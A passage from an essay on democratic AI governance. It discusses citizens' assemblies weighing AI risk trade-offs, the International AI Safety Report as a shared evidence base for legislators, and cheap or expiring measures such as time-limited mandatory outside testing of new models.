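In the same month, 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals on AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and human control.

None of these panels tried to settle whether AI will cause human extinction, and asking them to would probably be a mistake. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judge what a society values and how much risk it should accept, which doesn't usually require them to diagnose a technical problem. Specialists could estimate p and r, while citizens decide how to weigh L against C. For example, citizens could say how many years of delay to new medicines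 they would accept to lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. But if specialists disagree about whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%, citizens will need to give an answer for each figure.

### A shared brief for legislators

Legislators rarely have a weekend to study one question, but they can read a summary that both sides have helped to write. The main one is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but doesn't recommend particular policies.

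A shared expert summary of the facts saves legislators from choosing their own experts and lets them see where the experts disagree. Two legislators who start from the same summary can also find out sooner whether they disagree about the danger, the remedy or how much to give up for it. But the dispute over AI safety is mostly about causes and forecasts, so even a perfect summary of the present facts would leave most of it unresolved.

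A large report also goes out of date quickly, because companies may release several new models while experts from dozens of countries are agreeing on the text. And if 50 legislators are relying on the same report when they say that AI is dangerous, or that the evidence is too weak to act on, their agreement counts as roughly one opinion.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while governments that wait for strong evidence may act too late. A legislator could vote now for measures that are cheap or easy to cancel, and have the expensive ones expire on a set date unless they have met a stated condition. For instance, a law could require outside testing of new models for two years and then lapse unless the tests had found dangers that the companies had missed.
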